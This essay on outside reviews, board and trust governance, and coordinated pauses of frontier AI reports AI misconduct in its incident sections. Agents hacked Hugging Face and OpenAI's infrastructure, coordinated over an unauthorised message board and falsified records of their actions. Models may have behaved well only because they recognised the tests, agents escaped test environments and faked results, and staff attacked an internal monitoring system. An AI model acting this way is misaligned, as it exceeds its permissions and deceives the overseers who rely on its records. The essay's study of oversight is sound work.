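How much a reviewer finds out depends mostly on access. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to manage safety. Internal reports and approval emails show which procedures it has set up, and interviews show whether staff follow them. System logs and tests of live systems show whether the safeguards work, but giving reviewers this access also exposes the company's most valuable secrets. Homewood and colleagues mention a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed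 companies between 2000 and 2020.

Anthropic's failure to run its biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' messages for eleven months shows why outside reviewers need access to company records. The classifiers were in its policy, so a reviewer would have needed the logs to discover that they weren't running. The review would also have had to take place during those eleven months. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months, even for the most ambitious companies. On that schedule, if the review date had nothing to do with the failure, there was an 11 in 12 chance that a review would fall within the eleven months. A review that did would have come, on average, five and a half months after the failure began.

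A vague promise is hard to check, however much access a reviewer has. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest turning promises into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, the controls might include two named people who monitor the case and a quarterly review of possible threats. The company, or a firm it hires, would write the controls and could set a low standard, but it would have to do so before the review. If OpenAI had turned "halt further development" into controls in 2025, it would have had to decide then which work a halt covered.

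Homewood and colleagues outline three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluator | An accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations and technical systems |
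| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it has fixed a few key areas | It does the same for a wider set of areas |
| Timing | When the company likes | Yearly | Yearly |

The reviewer can't stop the company at any of these levels. The company chooses the key areas and the actions it will delay, and it may choose to act only on findings it agrees with. It can limit its own freedom by announcing those choices before the review, but someone would still have to hold it to them.

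Each kind of reviewer has weaknesses. Large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know the models but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review. Either might be lenient with a client it hoped to keep. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews, but none is known to have delayed a model.

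### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been doing something closer to an adequacy review, judging whether Anthropic's evidence supports the company's conclusions about its models' risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews and covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR's staff had seen passages that Anthropic left out of the public report. They worried that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and they pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

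The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring.

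Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five of them had first given a different answer. Anthropic had contacted those five before publishing to clarify what they meant, and METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Outsiders rarely see a borderline determination in this much detail.

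METR (2026) still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated any important field of research. With only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release, so a similar review at that stage might well have disagreed with Anthropic. METR began this review on 6 March, when the model was already on sale, and published it on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not.

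### Investigating the 2026 incidents

After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but on narrow terms. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on a single week in July. OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents in training, the models' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and its plans for fixing the problems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they had to rely heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

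The team still found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their actions. OpenAI invited the team back twice, once to answer its questions and once to fill gaps it had found in the data.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Any reviewer that needs a company's permission to return faces the same pressure, even if it is unpaid.

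On 22 October METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had released Astra seven weeks earlier, after making such monitoring one of its main internal protections. The test would have been more useful before the release, when OpenAI could still have fixed the weaknesses or delayed Astra.

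Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to discover another incident before the review began. In July, the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed the three incidents it found. In August, its staff were gathering transcripts for METR when they noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with the option of an extension, and allowed employees to share confidential information.

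Anthropic extended METR's access again on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain material, such as customer data and some details of its models' design. METR can tell the public about any removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

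This arrangement makes it riskier for a company like Tarn to avoid penalties by calling an alarming result inconclusive, because six outsiders have seen the result and can publish their disagreement. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of practice.

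Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

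The closest METR has come to changing a formal determination was in November. METR had already estimated that Anthropic was close to its AI research threshold. On 5 November, METR published its review of the research section of Anthropic's August report, and five days later Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The review may have made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying it had not. But Anthropic based its decision on its own expectations about future models, and no public evidence shows that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

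METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data. Companies still decide whether to grant that access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

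### Boards, trusts and founders

Unlike an outside reviewer, a board can give the company's managers orders. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release, though there is no public record of it doing so. OpenAI's directors used an even greater power in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. No test result had prompted the dismissal, but his return showed that directors may be unable to enforce a decision that staff and investors oppose.

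Anthropic described its structure when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. A single share, held through the seven co-founders' holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so public shareholders have very little say. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

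Anthropic's governance and its founders' pledges make a costly pause easier to sustain if the company's leaders want one. If Anthropic paused for six months and its share price fell by a third, its public shareholders couldn't replace the directors with people who promised to resume work, as shareholders in an ordinary company could. The trustees who choose most of the board wouldn't directly lose money. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their votes.

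The same structure would protect a decision to continue. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called a general pause undesirable. Outside investors could not overrule him, whether they were worried about safety or profits. The voting rules also don't remove the pressure to continue that can come from competitors, customers and employees with shares.

The trust is the main check on the founders, but its power is indirect. It can choose directors who would delay a model, though no published rule lets it delay one itself. Its power has no end date, but Anthropic's governing documents allow that power to be amended. Directors who might have to overrule the founders will also need information from people other than the founders' staff. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report. Mowshowitz noted at the time that it hadn't, and thought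 it should at least do so for the next report.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

Even a board that wants to pause may hesitate if rivals will continue. Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme for this problem. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
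3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. The others improve theirs where necessary.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The four versions differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

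| | Voluntary | Agreement between developers | Shared auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developers or outsiders | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
| Who tells the other developers | The developer, by publishing the result | The developer | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who checks that they pause | The public and whistleblowers | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
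| Who decides when work resumes | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett liked the voluntary version least. They thought the law should eventually require pauses, because only a government has both strong enforcement powers and democratic authority. Until then, they favoured a shared auditor, which would apply the same tests to everyone and probably be less biased than the companies.

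In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, which has since become METR, could do this job. METR now does part of it. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. However, no known agreement lets METR tell one company to pause because another's model has failed a test.

If the four companies had adopted the shared-auditor version, OpenAI's Astra result in August would have gone to the other three. Anthropic would then have had to pause work on any similar model. But Alaga and Schuett left open how to define "similar", and Anthropic would have had good commercial reasons to argue that its Mythos models were different. The actual events were much less orderly. Axios reported in mid-August that OpenAI was pausing some work days after Anthropic had said its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.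 At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading company might declare a danger to stop its rivals from catching up, and a trailing one might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Companies might also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause, then make a sudden jump when it ended. And a pause for safety research might not stop progress in capabilities, since some safety techniques also make models more useful.

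### The letter and the proposed limits

The 2026 incidents increased support for coordination among the people who would have to carry it out. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

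Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with that summer's training pauses. It may have helped, but both companies had just lost control of models, which was reason enough to pause. The letter didn't commit any signatory to a pause. Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety before speed, which it had already made, from pacing across the industry, which would require governments and companies to coordinate.

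On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer could pass one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, triggered by general ability instead of a particular dangerous skill.

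Pachocki suggested measuring that ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), and perplexity is based on the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next. If *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word *i*, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

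Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because every developer could run its model on the same text and report one number, without arguing over whether a biology quiz tests the ability to build a weapon.

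Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could then stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous.

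That last objection is especially serious because, as Nolan reports, both companies had identified their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the summer's incidents. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that had contributed to those incidents. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, but developers would also need tests of what models can do. Setting thresholds for those tests would raise the same arguments that a single number was supposed to avoid.

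### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then have less choice and may pay more. A joint pause by AI developers could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett warned that it might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States or Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and that American courts might not accept public safety as a defence.

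On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). This is a bold claim, since people can support the same policy without agreeing to do anything, and no court appears to have ruled on it. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even public discussion of a pause.

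Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their objection is reasonable, because companies could use a broad exemption to discuss prices or shut out smaller rivals. Regulators could use guidance to say which conversations they don't intend to challenge. Guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, though, so it wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

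Alaga and Schuett suggested ways to reduce the legal risk without an exemption. Each company could promise to pause without discussing the promise with its rivals. An auditor or regulator could also tell companies about a failed test, so that the companies didn't have to exchange commercial secrets. These precautions would probably help, but a company that couldn't talk to its rivals would have more trouble finding out whether they intended to pause.

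### What a verifiable pause would need

A company deciding whether to pause needs some confidence, though not certainty, that its rivals are pausing too. In the earlier example, Tarn will pause without any penalty if it thinks its rivals are more likely than not to pause. But a public announcement may not persuade it, since a company can announce a pause and carry on in private.

Someone would first have to confirm that the model the auditor tested is the one the company uses or sells. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. They suggest comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a model's weights. If anyone changes the weights, the hash will almost certainly change. The company that owns the data centre could check that the tested and deployed models have the same hash. An auditor could also give both models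 the same secret questions and compare the answers. Either check would need repeating whenever the developer updated the model.

Confirming that training has stopped is harder. Cloud companies could refuse to supply computing power during a pause, as Alaga and Schuett suggest, but developers would still need some to serve existing customers and do safety research. Evidence that chips were in use therefore wouldn't show whether a company was still training models. An outside inspector would need records of individual training runs and enough expertise to notice if the company had relabelled capability research as safety work. METR's staff at Anthropic may now have that kind of access, but a joint pause would require inspectors with similar access at every major developer.

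Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pause can be verifiable without being predictable. Inspectors could have confirmed that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, but nobody could have predicted it from the company's framework. A pause is predictable only if the company says in advance what will trigger it, what work will stop and what must happen before that work resumes.

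Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, put less emphasis on fixed rules. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. She is right that a fixed delay could be too short for one model and needlessly long for another. But "enough time" helps with forecasting only if the standards are public. Otherwise, the company can decide it has had enough time whenever it wants to resume.

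Anthropic's postponed training run will soon test this. METR's staff should be able to see when it starts and report what they find without asking permission, but they will still have no published standard for judging the decision.
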